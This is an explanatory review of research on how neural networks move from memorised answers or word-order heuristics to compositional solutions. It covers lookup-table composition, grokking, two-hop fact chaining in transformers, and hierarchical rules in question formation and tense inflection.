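# Early shortcuts and late composition: how neural networks come to combine what they have learned

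## What does it mean to learn a shortcut first and a compositional solution later?

A compositional solution computes an answer by applying reusable parts one after another, so it also works on new combinations of those parts. A shortcut is any solution that fits the training data without computing the answer from such parts. *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance* (Hupkes, Singh and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a walk through a strange city. Someone who knows one road from the hotel to the conference site, and another from the site to a restaurant, can join the two to get from the hotel to the restaurant. Someone who has memorised the whole walk as a single route won't know how to reach the restaurant if they arrive at the conference site from a gym instead. In experiments on small networks, the shortcut often appears early in training, and the compositional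 solution appears much later, or never.

A neural network is a mathematical function whose output depends on a large number of adjustable values, its weights. Training starts with random weights and a set of examples, each an input paired with the correct answer. At every step, a program runs some of the examples through the network and measures the error as a single number, the loss. It then calculates which small change to each weight would lower the loss, and adjusts the weights accordingly. A training run repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, thousands or millions of times. Because the error depends only on the answers, a memorised list and a real calculation that give the same answers on every training example have the same error. Which of the two the network learns must therefore depend on the starting weights, the order of the examples, the design of the network, or a penalty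 that the researcher adds to the loss.

Researchers therefore test the network on examples kept out of training. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is the share of correct answers on held-out examples drawn in the same way as the training examples. Researchers can also build test examples on which shortcuts fail, for instance by using kinds of combinations that never occurred in training. Accuracy on these is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy.

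### The lookup-table task

Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni (2018), in *Memorize or generalize?*, designed a task whose parts are trivial, so all the difficulty lies in combining them. Their lookup tables are arbitrary one-to-one mappings of the eight three-bit strings (000 to 111) onto the same eight strings. There are 8! = 40,320 such tables, and since each is arbitrary, a network can learn one only by rote. Composing two tables means feeding the output of one into the other.

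Here are three of the eight rows for two of their tables, *g* and *c*, together with the composition that applies *g* and then *c*:

| Input | *g* | *c* | *g*, then *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 010 | 100 | 101 |
| 001 | 110 | 000 | 111 |
| 010 | 001 | 101 | 000 |

In the top row, *g* turns 000 into 010, and *c* turns 010 into 101. (The second row uses an entry of *c* outside the three rows, 110 → 111.) Suppose that the training data contain the full tables for *g* and *c*, plus the composition for six of its eight inputs, and that 010 is one of the two inputs left out. A network could store the six composed answers as a list (000 gives 101, 001 gives 111, and so on), or it could look up *g* and then look up *c*. Either way, it would answer every training example correctly.

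The list and the chained lookup differ on the withheld input, 010. The list has no entry for it, but the chained lookup applies *g* to get 001 and then *c* to get the correct output, 000.

A third possibility is that the network guesses by elimination, which makes a middling score on such a test hard to interpret. A composition of one-to-one tables is itself one-to-one, so six known outputs leave only two candidates for the two withheld inputs. A network that exploited this could guess the final output correctly half the time without chaining anything. A harder test prevents this by keeping a whole composition out of training, such as *c* followed by *g*. The list and the guessing rule then have no known outputs to use, but the chained lookup still works because it needs only the two single tables. It takes 001 to 000 by *c*, and then 000 to 010 by *g*.

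Liška and colleagues ran the easier of these tests on 50,000 recurrent networks, which process their input one symbol at a time and carry a running memory forward. They generated eight random tables, composed them in all 64 ordered pairs, and withheld two inputs from each pair, which gave 128 test items. Each network trained on a million examples of single tables, then on a million more that mixed single and composed tables. Most became nearly perfect on the training items. The average score on the withheld items was 19.6%, well above the 4.56% scored by comparison networks for which the names of the compositions carried no consistent information, but far from a solution. About 2% of the networks scored above 80%, and 0.75% scored above 90%.

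The network design allowed a chained solution, but ordinary training rarely arrived at one. In a separate experiment, Liška and colleagues prescribed the internal states that a smaller network of the same type should pass through, and it answered 96% of single and composed items correctly. Which runs succeeded in ordinary training depended largely on chance. When the researchers retrained one of the best networks 1,000 times from its original starting weights, the scores spread out much as they did from one of the worst starting points. They concluded that the random order of examples and weight updates had made the difference.

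Even the successful networks were only partly compositional. The input named each composition by a two-letter code, and from further runs, including 5,000 with shuffled codes, Liška and colleagues inferred that the networks treated each code as one indivisible label. Such a network can learn from six examples what "gc" requires and apply it to the other two inputs, but it cannot work out what an unfamiliar code requires. Consistent with this, networks trained on only some of the compositions did poorly on the rest, though the researchers report that result only in a footnote, without numbers.

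Hupkes and colleagues included the harder tests in the task. They tested networks on compositions held out of training, and on tables that had appeared in training individually but never in a pair. Their ordinary recurrent networks fit the training data almost perfectly but, regardless of size, never averaged more than 30% accuracy on the held-out data.

The same gap remains in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of two to six random lookup tables over the letters of the alphabet. The networks scored between 90% and 100% on new input strings for the sequences they had trained on. On unseen sequences, networks trained to give only the final answer scored exactly 0% at every length, while those trained to write out each intermediate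 result were close to perfect. Writing out the steps is not always enough, however, because Liška's recurrent networks also had to produce the intermediate result and mostly failed.

A sequence can also be unseen without testing composition. When Pruthi and colleagues added a table that leaves its input unchanged, the answer-only networks rose from 0% to near-perfect scores on unseen sequences with a fixed number of working tables. The rise came from a flaw in the test. The sequence "*g*, then nothing, then *c*" is a new string of symbols, but it does the same thing as "*g*, then *c*, then nothing", so a network can answer it from what it has stored about the other. Pruthi and colleagues propose counting a test combination as out-of-distribution only if its overall mapping from input to output is new. By that standard, some published successes at composition provide little evidence of it.

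A network that gives only final answers can still learn to compose. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, Ali (2026) took eight random permutations of 16 symbols, trained a two-layer transformer on 45 of their 64 ordered pairs, and tested it on the other 19. With the same data and network, accuracy on the unseen pairs was about 15% without weight decay (a penalty that steadily shrinks the weights), which Ali counts as chance level, and about 91% with weight decay throughout training.

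### Memorised tables and heuristics

The stored list in the lookup-table task is an example of memorisation. The network keeps each training answer separately, which doesn't help it with unseen examples. Other shortcuts partly generalise. A heuristic, for example, is a simple general rule that gives the same answers as the correct rule on the training distribution but not everywhere.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example of a shortcut, in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit these pictures: judge by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. The network learned position. It did very well on new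 pictures with the same layout, but did no better than random guessing once the shapes could appear elsewhere. A person would have expected it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures shows that shape is the intended rule.

From cases like this Geirhos and colleagues build a taxonomy of nested sets. The widest contains every possible decision rule, most of them useless. Inside it lie the rules that fit the training data, then the rules that also pass an ID test, and at the centre the intended solution, which passes OOD tests as well. Each of the three solutions that matter for composition has a place in this scheme:

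| Solution | Training examples | ID test | OOD test | Term in Geirhos and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised table | correct | fails | fails | overfitting |
| Heuristic | correct | passes | fails | shortcut |
| Compositional solution | correct | passes | passes | intended solution |

Geirhos and colleagues thus use "shortcut" only for the heuristic. For questions about composition, a wider sense that includes the memorised table is more practical, because the line between the two depends on how the experimenter splits the data. Ali's training set contains all 16 symbols for each of its 45 pairs, which leaves no in-distribution example to hold out. A memorised table therefore looks flawless until someone tests a new pair, just as a heuristic would.

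If in-distribution accuracy rises while out-of-distribution accuracy stays flat, the network has moved beyond memorisation but may have learned only a heuristic.

### Grokking

The best-known case of late learning comes from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), which trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. One table was for division modulo 97, which uses the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and wraps results around to stay in that range. Each number was encoded as a separate symbol that carried no information about its size. With half of all the equations in the training set, training accuracy was close to perfect before 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely changed until about 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. Such a rise in held-out accuracy, long after training accuracy has reached its ceiling, is now called grokking.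 The delay depended heavily on the amount of data. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25% to 30% of the entries in training, removing one more percent of the data lengthened the median delay by 40% to 50%. With much larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy rose at closer to the same time.

That experiment used an ID test, since Power and colleagues divided the equations at random. Structural grokking, a term from Murty, Sharma and colleagues' *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023), is a rise in OOD accuracy long after ID accuracy has reached its ceiling. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) points out that the network also starts from a different solution in structural grokking, where it abandons a simple rule that already worked on familiar sentences rather than a memorised table.

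### Three claims to test

The phrase "shortcut first, composition later" bundles together three claims, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others.

One claim is that networks learn shortcuts first. The lookup-table scores cannot settle this, because Liška and colleagues measured generalisation at the end of training, and a network that finished with a chained solution may or may not have memorised a list on the way. Only repeated tests during training can show the order. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) tracks partial skills as small transformers learn arithmetic, and proposes that the network first fits whichever correlations between input and output are easiest to learn. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues instead that networks are biased towards compositional mappings and learn them more efficiently, because examples with a shared structure push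 the weights in the same direction. Both positions could hold, since a compositional mapping could be easier to learn than an arbitrary one of the same size, while a crude rule that covers most of the training data could be easier than either.

Another claim, that composition comes later, can only be true of runs that eventually learn to compose, and most of the lookup-table runs did not. But researchers sometimes conclude that a network never learns to compose because they stopped training too soon, which is how Murty and colleagues explain earlier reports that transformers fail on their tests. A convincing case requires a single run in which OOD accuracy is still low when training accuracy reaches its ceiling, and then rises.

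The last claim is that composition comes slowly, but the best-known figures are a poor guide to how long it usually takes. Power and colleagues found that weight decay speeds up generalisation, and they left it out of the division run to emphasise how late improvement can begin. "Slowly" can mean a long wait before any improvement or a gradual improvement once it starts, and a run can show one without the other. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) still treats what determines the length of the wait as a research question, and warns that the delay can have different causes even when learning curves look similar.

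## How does a transformer go from memorising answers to chaining facts?

*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tracked transformers throughout training on questions that chain two facts. If Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The two premises are atomic facts, and the conclusion is an inferred fact. Michelle is the bridge entity, which is not named in the question "When was Barack's wife born?" The transformers had to answer such questions without first writing down the bridge entity.

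### A world of random facts

Wang and colleagues made up their facts at random, which leaves little room for educated guesses (such as that spouses are usually close in age). Their main data set has 2,000 entities and 200 types of relation, all of them meaningless symbols. Each entity has 20 of these relations, and each relation leads to a randomly chosen entity, which makes 40,000 atomic facts. Two facts form a chain if one ends at the entity where the other begins:

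(*h*, *r*₁, *b*) and (*b*, *r*₂, *t*) ⟹ (*h*, *r*₁, *r*₂, *t*)

In the example, *h* is Barack, *r*₁ is "wife", *b* is Michelle, *r*₂ is "born in" and *t* is 1964. The network reads *h*, *r*₁ and *r*₂ and has to predict *t*.

The researchers then randomly split the 40,000 atomic facts into 38,000 chained facts (95%) and 2,000 isolated facts. The chained facts appear in training both singly and as parts of two-step questions, while the isolated facts appear only singly. The training set contains all the atomic facts and a random selection of the inferred facts that follow from the chained ones.

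The ID test uses two-step questions that are missing from the training set but consist of chained facts. The OOD test uses two-step questions in which both facts are isolated. It therefore measures systematic generalisation, which means applying a learned rule to parts that the network has learned individually but never had to combine with anything in training.

The network was an eight-layer transformer, built like OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 and trained from scratch. In the main run, the training set had 7.2 inferred facts for every chained atomic fact. By about step 14,000, the network got more than 99% of the training examples right, but its ID accuracy had never been higher than 9.2%. ID accuracy then rose close to 100% by roughly step 700,000, after about 50 times as many steps. OOD accuracy was still zero when the researchers stopped training at 2 million steps.

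So ID accuracy shows grokking, but OOD accuracy never rises, which means there is no structural grokking. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found the same near-zero OOD accuracy on a smaller graph with 200 entities and 20 relations, until they changed the format of the atomic facts given to the network.

### The ratio of inferred to atomic facts

The delay depended strongly on the ratio of inferred to atomic facts in training. Wang and colleagues varied this ratio from 3.6 to 18, and ID accuracy rose sooner at higher ratios. At a ratio of 18, ID accuracy reached 96.7% before training accuracy had levelled off, so there was hardly any delay.

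A higher ratio also means a larger training set, and earlier work had explained grokking by a critical amount of data. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues fixed the ratio at 9 and compared graphs with 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 entities. The lag between training accuracy and ID accuracy, measured in epochs (complete passes through the data), was about the same on all three graphs. They concluded that the make-up of the data matters, rather than the amount. The delay in steps still grows with the graph, because each pass through a larger training set takes more steps.

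The ratio of inferred to atomic facts can't exceed about 19, because every chained fact ends at an entity with 20 facts of its own, on average 19 of which are also chained facts. A ratio of 7.2 therefore puts about 38% of all possible chains into the training set, and a ratio of 18 about 95%. Every entity had 20 relations in all these experiments, so the ratio and the share of possible chains covered rose together, and their effects can't be separated. Seen as an effect of coverage, the result resembles Power and colleagues' finding in arithmetic that the delay shrank as training included a larger share of the table.

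How often a fact serves as the second step in training questions also seems to matter. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a network that was still improving did better on new questions whose second fact had played that role more often.

According to Wang and colleagues, the ratio of inferred to atomic facts matters because a network that chains facts has less to store than one that memorises every answer, and this advantage grows with the number of inferred facts. Real-world knowledge may offer few inferred facts per atomic fact. When Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) extended grokking to real-world facts, they added synthetic facts to raise the ratio far enough for grokking to occur.

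Other changes had smaller effects. Larger networks needed fewer steps but otherwise behaved the same. When entities had two-part names and shared those parts with other entities, ID accuracy still always rose, but later.

### Inside the network

A network that passes the ID test but fails the OOD test seems to have learned a heuristic. Wang and colleagues looked inside the network to check what it was computing.

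A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each symbol of its input. Each layer updates every hidden state using only the states at that position and earlier ones. For the input *h*, *r*₁, *r*₂, the hidden states form a grid with a column for each symbol and a row for each layer. The answer comes out at the top of the *r*₂ column.

The researchers used two methods to study the grid. One is the logit lens. A transformer normally converts only its last hidden state into a score for every symbol in its vocabulary, and the symbol with the highest score is its answer. The logit lens applies the same conversion to a state from an earlier layer. If Michelle gets the highest score there, the bridge entity is decodable from that state.

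A readable state may still have no influence on the answer, so the researchers also used causal tracing, which has three steps:

1. Run the network on an ordinary question and record all the hidden states.
2. Run it on an altered question with a different answer. To study a state in the *r*₁ column, for example, replace "wife" with another relation.
3. Run the ordinary question again, but overwrite the one state under study with its counterpart from the altered run. Check whether the answer changes.

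The causal strength of that state, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of questions on which the answer changes. Wang and colleagues measured it on 300 training questions at many points during training.

In the fully trained network, they found a circuit with two halves that meet at layer 5:

- **Layers 1 to 5 find the bridge entity.** In the *r*₁ column, they combine "Barack" and "wife", and the state at layer 5 then holds Michelle. Meanwhile, the *r*₂ column carries "born in" upwards. Its state at layer 5 doesn't depend on *h* or *r*₁, since changing those symbols has no effect on it.
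- **Layers 6 to 8 look up the second fact.** They bring Michelle and "born in" together in the *r*₂ column and produce 1964.

In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this division of labour in their own network of the same design. They prevented the *r*₂ column from drawing on the *r*₁ column in three neighbouring layers at a time. This cut accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8 but made almost no difference in the lower layers.

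The first half of the circuit forms before the second. When training accuracy peaked, Wang and colleagues could already read the bridge entity at layer 5 of the *r*₁ column, but overwriting that state rarely changed the answer. The state's influence on the answer grew strongly over the following steps, while "born in" became easier to read at layer 5 of its own column. They infer that the network at first linked each combination of three symbols directly to a stored answer, and that the upper layers learned to look up the second fact during the delay.

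Zhang and colleagues saw more direct signs of the stored answers. After 3,000 steps, when their network was still memorising, the final answer was becoming probable inside it before the bridge entity had clearly formed. By 100,000 steps, the logit lens showed the same pattern as in the finished network.

So the trained network does compose facts, even though it fails the OOD test. Its circuit works only for certain facts because the upper layers need their own copy of every fact they look up, and Wang and colleagues argue that training never stores copies of the isolated facts there.

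### Three phases and four tests

An isolated fact can be the first step of a question, the second step, or both. Ye and colleagues tested these cases separately, using a graph of the same size and the same ratio of 7.2. They labelled each test with two letters, one for each step, where I (in-distribution) means a chained fact and O (out-of-distribution) means an isolated one.

| Test | First fact | Second fact | Accuracy in long runs |
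|---|---|---|---|
| Test-II | chained | chained | close to 100%, after a delay |
| Test-OI | isolated | chained | rises after a longer delay |
| Test-IO | chained | isolated | near zero |
| Test-OO | isolated | isolated | near zero |

Training went through three phases. In the memorisation phase, the network fit the training data but could answer very few new questions. In the second phase, accuracy on Test-II rose, which is the improvement Wang and colleagues had seen. In the last phase, which took longer still, the network also learned to answer Test-OI questions.

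Ye's network had partial success on OOD questions and Wang's had none because the two groups counted different questions as OOD. Wang's OOD test contains only questions with two isolated facts, so it corresponds to Test-OO, where Ye's network also failed. Wang and colleagues had no test like Test-OI. When Zhang and colleagues ran all four tests on a network they had trained for 3.5 million steps, Test-OI accuracy reached more than 80%, while Test-IO and Test-OO accuracy stayed near zero. Wang's result therefore holds for questions whose second fact is isolated, but does not extend to those in which only the first is.

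Ye and colleagues also trained a network only on two-step questions, with no atomic facts. Its training data never included the bridge entity as an answer, but it still learned to answer Test-II questions, though much later. Atomic facts therefore speed up the change from memorising to chaining but are not required for it.

### A readable bridge entity is not evidence of reasoning

If researchers can read "Michelle" in the middle of a network that is working on Barack's wife, it is tempting to conclude that the network is reasoning in steps. Ye and colleagues tested this by measuring how often the logit lens gave the correct bridge entity at layer 5 of the *r*₁ column:

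| Phase | First fact chained | First fact isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 92.1% | 67.7% |
| Test-II accuracy rises | 98.8% | 81.3% |
| Test-OI accuracy rises | 99.9% | 99.8% |

The bridge entity was readable for 92.1% of the chained facts while the network was still memorising.

To find out whether the network could use such a state, Ye and colleagues developed a method called cross-query semantic patching. Suppose one question is when Barack's wife was born, and another is where Ada's brother lives. The researchers copy the state that should represent Michelle from the first question into the same place in the second. If the upper layers can use it, the network should now output where Michelle lives. Neither original question has that answer, so the network can't produce it by recalling a stored answer to either one. The test is stricter than causal tracing, which checks only whether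 an answer changes, not whether it changes to the right one.

During memorisation, patching almost never worked at any layer or position. Once the network could answer new questions, patching worked mainly in the middle layers of the *r*₁ column. The bridge entity was therefore readable in the network before the network could use it.

This is because a state in the *r*₁ column can't depend on *r*₂, which comes later in the input. The state is therefore the same for the atomic question "Barack, wife" and the two-step question "Barack, wife, born in". Training on the atomic fact already pushes this state towards Michelle, so the bridge entity could be just as readable in a network that had never seen a two-step question.

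Ye and colleagues' second argument is weaker. They report no significant difference in readability between chained and isolated facts in the middle phase, although the network could use only the chained ones as a first step. This holds when the copied state passes through the remaining layers before the researchers read it (99.9% for chained facts and 98.6% for isolated ones), but the direct readings in the table differ (98.8% and 81.3%). The comparison with the memorisation phase doesn't have this problem.

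A network may also chain facts without a readable bridge entity. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a network on the chained facts only within two-step questions, never as atomic facts. Early in training, the network could answer questions about some of the withheld atomic facts, which suggests that it represented the bridge entity in a readable form. It later lost this ability, while its accuracy on Test-II kept rising.

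*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that in large language models, the final answer is often readable at the same layer as the bridge entity, or at an earlier one. This is a further reason for caution, because if a model worked through a question in order, the bridge entity should become readable first.

Zhang and colleagues describe the bridge entity as not yet clearly formed during memorisation. This may still be compatible with Ye's 92.1%, because Zhang and colleagues measured the entity's probability, and a symbol can have the highest score while its probability is modest. In both studies, the network answered training questions correctly before it could chain facts.

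### What changes when the network starts to chain

Many facts can lead to the same bridge entity. For example, Michelle is both Barack's wife and Malia's mother. Ye and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the states that different facts produce for one entity. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

During memorisation, the states for the same entity were scattered. As accuracy on Test-II rose, the states from chained facts formed a cluster. The states from isolated facts joined it later, as accuracy on Test-OI rose. This suggests that the phases came in this order because the upper layers learn to look up facts about Michelle from states in one region, and the model can answer a new question once its first fact produces a state in that region.

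This is only a correlation, so Zhang and colleagues tested it by intervening. In a two-step training question, they replaced the state for the bridge entity with a state for the same entity taken from a different fact, and checked whether the answer was still correct. Early in training it usually wasn't. Replacements from chained facts began to preserve the correct answer as Test-II accuracy rose, and replacements from isolated facts did so later, as Test-OI accuracy rose. Inserting random noise instead lowered accuracy, so the network was not ignoring the state.

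Clustering alone is not enough for correct answers. Ye and colleagues repeated their experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger transformer, and trained a small network on three-step questions. In both cases, the states for chained facts clustered early, but accuracy on new questions made only of chained facts rose gradually afterwards. The networks still had to learn how to use a well-formed bridge entity, which fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the second half of the circuit forms late.

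The clusters also show why an isolated fact can work as the first step. It only has to produce a state that the upper layers can already use, and those layers have already been trained to apply the second fact. Ye and colleagues call this success "illusory" because it depends on the chained facts. When they removed the atomic versions of the chained facts from training, accuracy on Test-OI stayed near chance. Accuracy rose when isolated facts made up 20% of all atomic facts, but not when they made up 50% or 70%. These results show that the success is fragile, but "illusory" goes too far, since the network does answer new questions correctly, and the patching experiments indicate that it does so through the bridge entity.

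### Late accuracy without the expected circuit

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question whether the long delay produces a new way of reasoning. They studied looped transformers, which pass their input through the same layers several times. Unlike standard transformers, these can learn to answer questions that combine two isolated facts. Training accuracy levelled off at about 100,000 steps. The bridge entity became consistently readable on these questions over the next 200,000 steps, but accuracy on them did not stabilise until after 1 million steps.

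He and colleagues then added training questions that paired each isolated fact with chained facts, placing the isolated fact first in some questions and second in others. The network now needed only about 300,000 steps, and the bridge entity was readable whenever the network correctly answered a question that combined two isolated facts. They conclude that a network learns early to route chained facts through the bridge entity, and that the remaining facts join this route during the long delay. The direct evidence comes only from looped transformers, and He and colleagues warn that it may not apply to standard ones.

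In another run, the added questions used the isolated facts only as the second step. Accuracy still rose late, as in grokking, but the bridge entity wasn't readable when the network answered correctly. He and colleagues call this "fake" grokking. Given Ye's results, the network may still have been chaining facts even though the bridge entity was unreadable.

A follow-up experiment better supports the label. He and colleagues taught their networks 2,000 new atomic facts, then asked questions that combined new facts with old ones. The "fake" grokked network memorised the new facts but couldn't chain them. Networks with a readable bridge entity could use a new fact as the first step almost immediately, but needed further training to use one as the second step.

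## How does a language model move from word order to sentence structure?

In experiments on grammar, models first learn a heuristic based on word order, whereas in fact chaining they first memorize answers. Further training sometimes replaces the heuristic with a rule based on how words group into phrases.

Most of this work uses two tasks that McCoy, Frank and Linzen developed. In question formation, the network must turn a statement into a yes/no question by moving an auxiliary verb (*do*, *does*, *don't* or *doesn't*) to the front. In tense inflection, it must change a past-tense sentence to the present, which means choosing between forms such as *smile* and *smiles*.

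Two rules compete in each task. The linear rule goes by word order: it moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, or matches the verb to the most recent noun. The hierarchical rule goes by sentence structure: it moves the auxiliary of the main clause, or matches the verb to its grammatical subject. Only the hierarchical rule gives correct English in these cases:

| Task | Input | Linear rule | Hierarchical rule |
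|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | My unicorn who doesn't sing does move. | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |
| Tense inflection | My zebra behind the peacocks smiled. | My zebra behind the peacocks smile. | My zebra behind the peacocks smiles. |

The two rules agree on every question and inflection in the training data. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the main auxiliary is also the first one, so both rules produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" In "My zebra behind the peacock smiled", both nouns are singular, so both rules produce "smiles". A network can therefore get every training and ID test example right with either rule. The OOD test consists only of sentences like those in the table.

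In question formation, researchers usually check only the first word of the output. A score of 100% then means the network follows the hierarchical rule, and 0% means it consistently follows the linear one. Picking one of the four auxiliaries at random would give about 25%.

Half of the 100,000 training examples for question formation end in a marker that signals a copying task, in which the network repeats the statement unchanged. The copied statements include sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move".

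### Improvement after the usual stopping point

Murty and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 layers for 300,000 steps. They repeated each run with ten seeds, the random numbers that fix the starting weights and the order of the data. When in-distribution accuracy levelled off, which is when researchers often stop training, networks of the best depth averaged less than 40% on the out-of-distribution test for question formation and less than 50% on the one for tense inflection. By the end of training, these averages had risen to nearly 90% and nearly 80%, and several runs scored almost perfectly.

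The question-formation score measures only whether the first word is correct, so it may overstate the networks' ability. DuSell and Cotterell (2025), in *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, also scored whole sentences. Their standard transformer, which they did not train far beyond convergence, usually put the correct auxiliary first. But it assigned a higher probability to the complete question formed by the linear rule than to the correct question.

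Network depth also mattered. Murty and colleagues counted the seeds whose out-of-distribution accuracy passed 80% at any point in training. Most seeds reached this threshold at intermediate depths, but few or none did in very shallow or very deep networks. Later studies used six layers for question formation and four for tense inflection.

Petty and Frank (2021) and Mueller and colleagues (2022) had reported failure, with out-of-distribution accuracy below 20%. Murty and colleagues therefore attribute these results mainly to early stopping. The earlier studies also used networks with one to three layers or with twelve, and the inverted U suggests that these depths are poor choices.

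To find out what distinguishes the best depth, Murty and colleagues measured how tree-like each network's computation was. They used a score that Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022) had introduced in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*. If a network builds up a sentence from its phrases, its representation of "my unicorn" should depend only on those two words. The method therefore computes two representations of every phrase, one from the whole sentence and one with the surrounding words blocked out. For a sentence *S* and a possible tree *T*, it adds up the distances between them:

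D(*S*, *T*) = sum over all phrases *p* in *T* of distance(*p* in context, *p* alone)

A parsing algorithm then looks for the tree *T*\* with the smallest total. The tree-structuredness score is the average, over many sentences, of

(mean of D(*S*, *T*) over random trees) − D(*S*, *T*\*)

A high score means one way of grouping the words fits the network much better than a random grouping. Without the subtraction, a network that ignored context altogether would look perfectly tree-like, because every tree would fit it.

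The score rose during training at every depth examined, and it was highest at the depth that generalised best. The size of the weights and the sparsity of attention also grew, but neither distinguished the successful depth from the others. The evidence is limited, since Murty and colleagues compared only three depths per task. Even networks that failed the OOD test arrived at trees close to the correct grammar, so having some tree structure is not enough to make a network apply the hierarchical rule.

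### The training objective

The earlier studies trained networks to produce an output sentence from an input sentence, and only errors in the output counted towards the loss. Murty and colleagues instead trained language models, which predict each word from the words before it, so errors in predicting the input sentence also counted.

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives on five tasks, including forming questions in German and turning active sentences into passive ones. In-distribution accuracy was close to 100% in almost every case. Only language modelling gave high out-of-distribution accuracy on all five tasks, averaging roughly 75% on English question formation and tense inflection. In question formation, the input-to-output objective still failed after 300,000 training steps, and none of its five seeds reached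 100%.

Early stopping therefore can't fully explain the earlier failures. Ahuja and colleagues think the training objective probably explains the disagreement, though their language models also reached high in-distribution accuracy long before high out-of-distribution accuracy. The earlier networks probably failed both because their objective was less suitable and because training stopped at the usual point, before even a suitable objective would have produced good results.

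The next-best model was a language model trained to predict only the output sentence. With twelve layers, it averaged 60% on question formation, and three of its five seeds scored 100%. Predicting the input is therefore not necessary, but it makes success more reliable. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that phrase structure helps a network predict whole sentences, even if a simpler rule could choose the first word of a question.

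### Two rules in one network

A network with a low OOD score may still have learned something about the hierarchical rule. Ahuja and colleagues searched partly trained networks for subnetworks that follow one rule or the other. They gave each attention head (a unit that moves information between words) an on/off switch, then trained the switches while leaving the network's weights unchanged. In one search, they used 100 OOD examples to find heads that together produce the hierarchical answer. In another, they looked for heads that answer training examples correctly but OOD examples incorrectly.

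After 15,000 steps, one full network scored 30% on the OOD test. Switching off some of its heads raised the score to 100%, while switching off a different selection lowered it to 0% without harming ID accuracy. The researchers repeated the searches throughout training:

- **About 6,000 steps:** they could first find a subnetwork that follows the linear rule.
- **About 9,000 steps:** they could also find one that follows the hierarchical rule, although the full network scored only 5%.
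- **The rest of training:** both subnetworks could usually still be found, even as the full network moved towards the hierarchical rule.

This suggests that much of the delay is the time the hierarchical rule takes to control the output, rather than the time it takes to form. Similarly, in fact chaining, researchers could read the bridge entity inside the network before the network could use it.

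However, the search for the hierarchical subnetwork uses OOD examples, so it may assemble the rule from useful parts rather than find it ready-made. Searches in untrained networks failed, which shows that the switches alone can't create a rule, but that doesn't rule out assembly from useful parts, because untrained networks don't contain any. Networks with only one head per layer averaged about 70% on the OOD test even though the searches found neither subnetwork in them, so competition between two subnetworks can't be the whole explanation.

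The linear subnetwork seems to depend on ambiguous data. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, the full network generalised perfectly within a few thousand steps. They then searched for a linear subnetwork using 128 different settings and found none.

Early rules can also leave traces that an ID test doesn't reveal. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to judge strings of brackets. The training data fit two rules, one that counts opening and closing brackets and one that checks whether they are properly nested. On the OOD test, some one-layer networks trained without weight decay judged each string by its first bracket alone. They can't have done this on familiar strings, because it would have produced many errors. Li and colleagues suspect that a circuit from early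 training was still active on unfamiliar input.

### Complex sentences select the rule

In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis ask which training sentences lead to the hierarchical rule. They distinguish two kinds:

- **Centre-embedded sentences** have a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move".
- **Right-branching sentences** put the extra clause at the end, as in "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait".

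Centre-embedded sentences can appear in the copying task but not among the training questions, where they would reveal the correct rule. Qin and colleagues kept the questions the same, varied the copying examples, and trained networks with 50 random seeds on each data set. In-distribution accuracy was always 100%. None of the 50 networks learned the hierarchical rule when the copying examples contained no centre-embedded sentences, or when there were no copying examples. When all the copying examples were centre-embedded, most networks strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.

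Qin and colleagues attribute this to what a language model has to predict. In a right-branching sentence, the auxiliary comes directly after its subject, so the model can predict the auxiliary's form from the previous word alone. In a centre-embedded sentence, the model has to keep track of the main subject across another clause with its own verb. Tracking sentence structure makes this easier.

This would also help explain Ahuja's result. A network can copy a centre-embedded sentence without analysing it, but a language model also has to predict the sentence the first time it appears. So although the questions never favour the hierarchical rule, the rest of the training data can.

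In tense inflection, the training examples can include both right-branching and centre-embedded sentences without revealing the rule, as long as the nouns agree in number. Qin and colleagues varied the share of centre-embedded sentences while keeping the total number of examples fixed. At 5%, most seeds scored below chance on right-branching OOD sentences and around chance on centre-embedded ones. When the share was 50%, most seeds succeeded on both.

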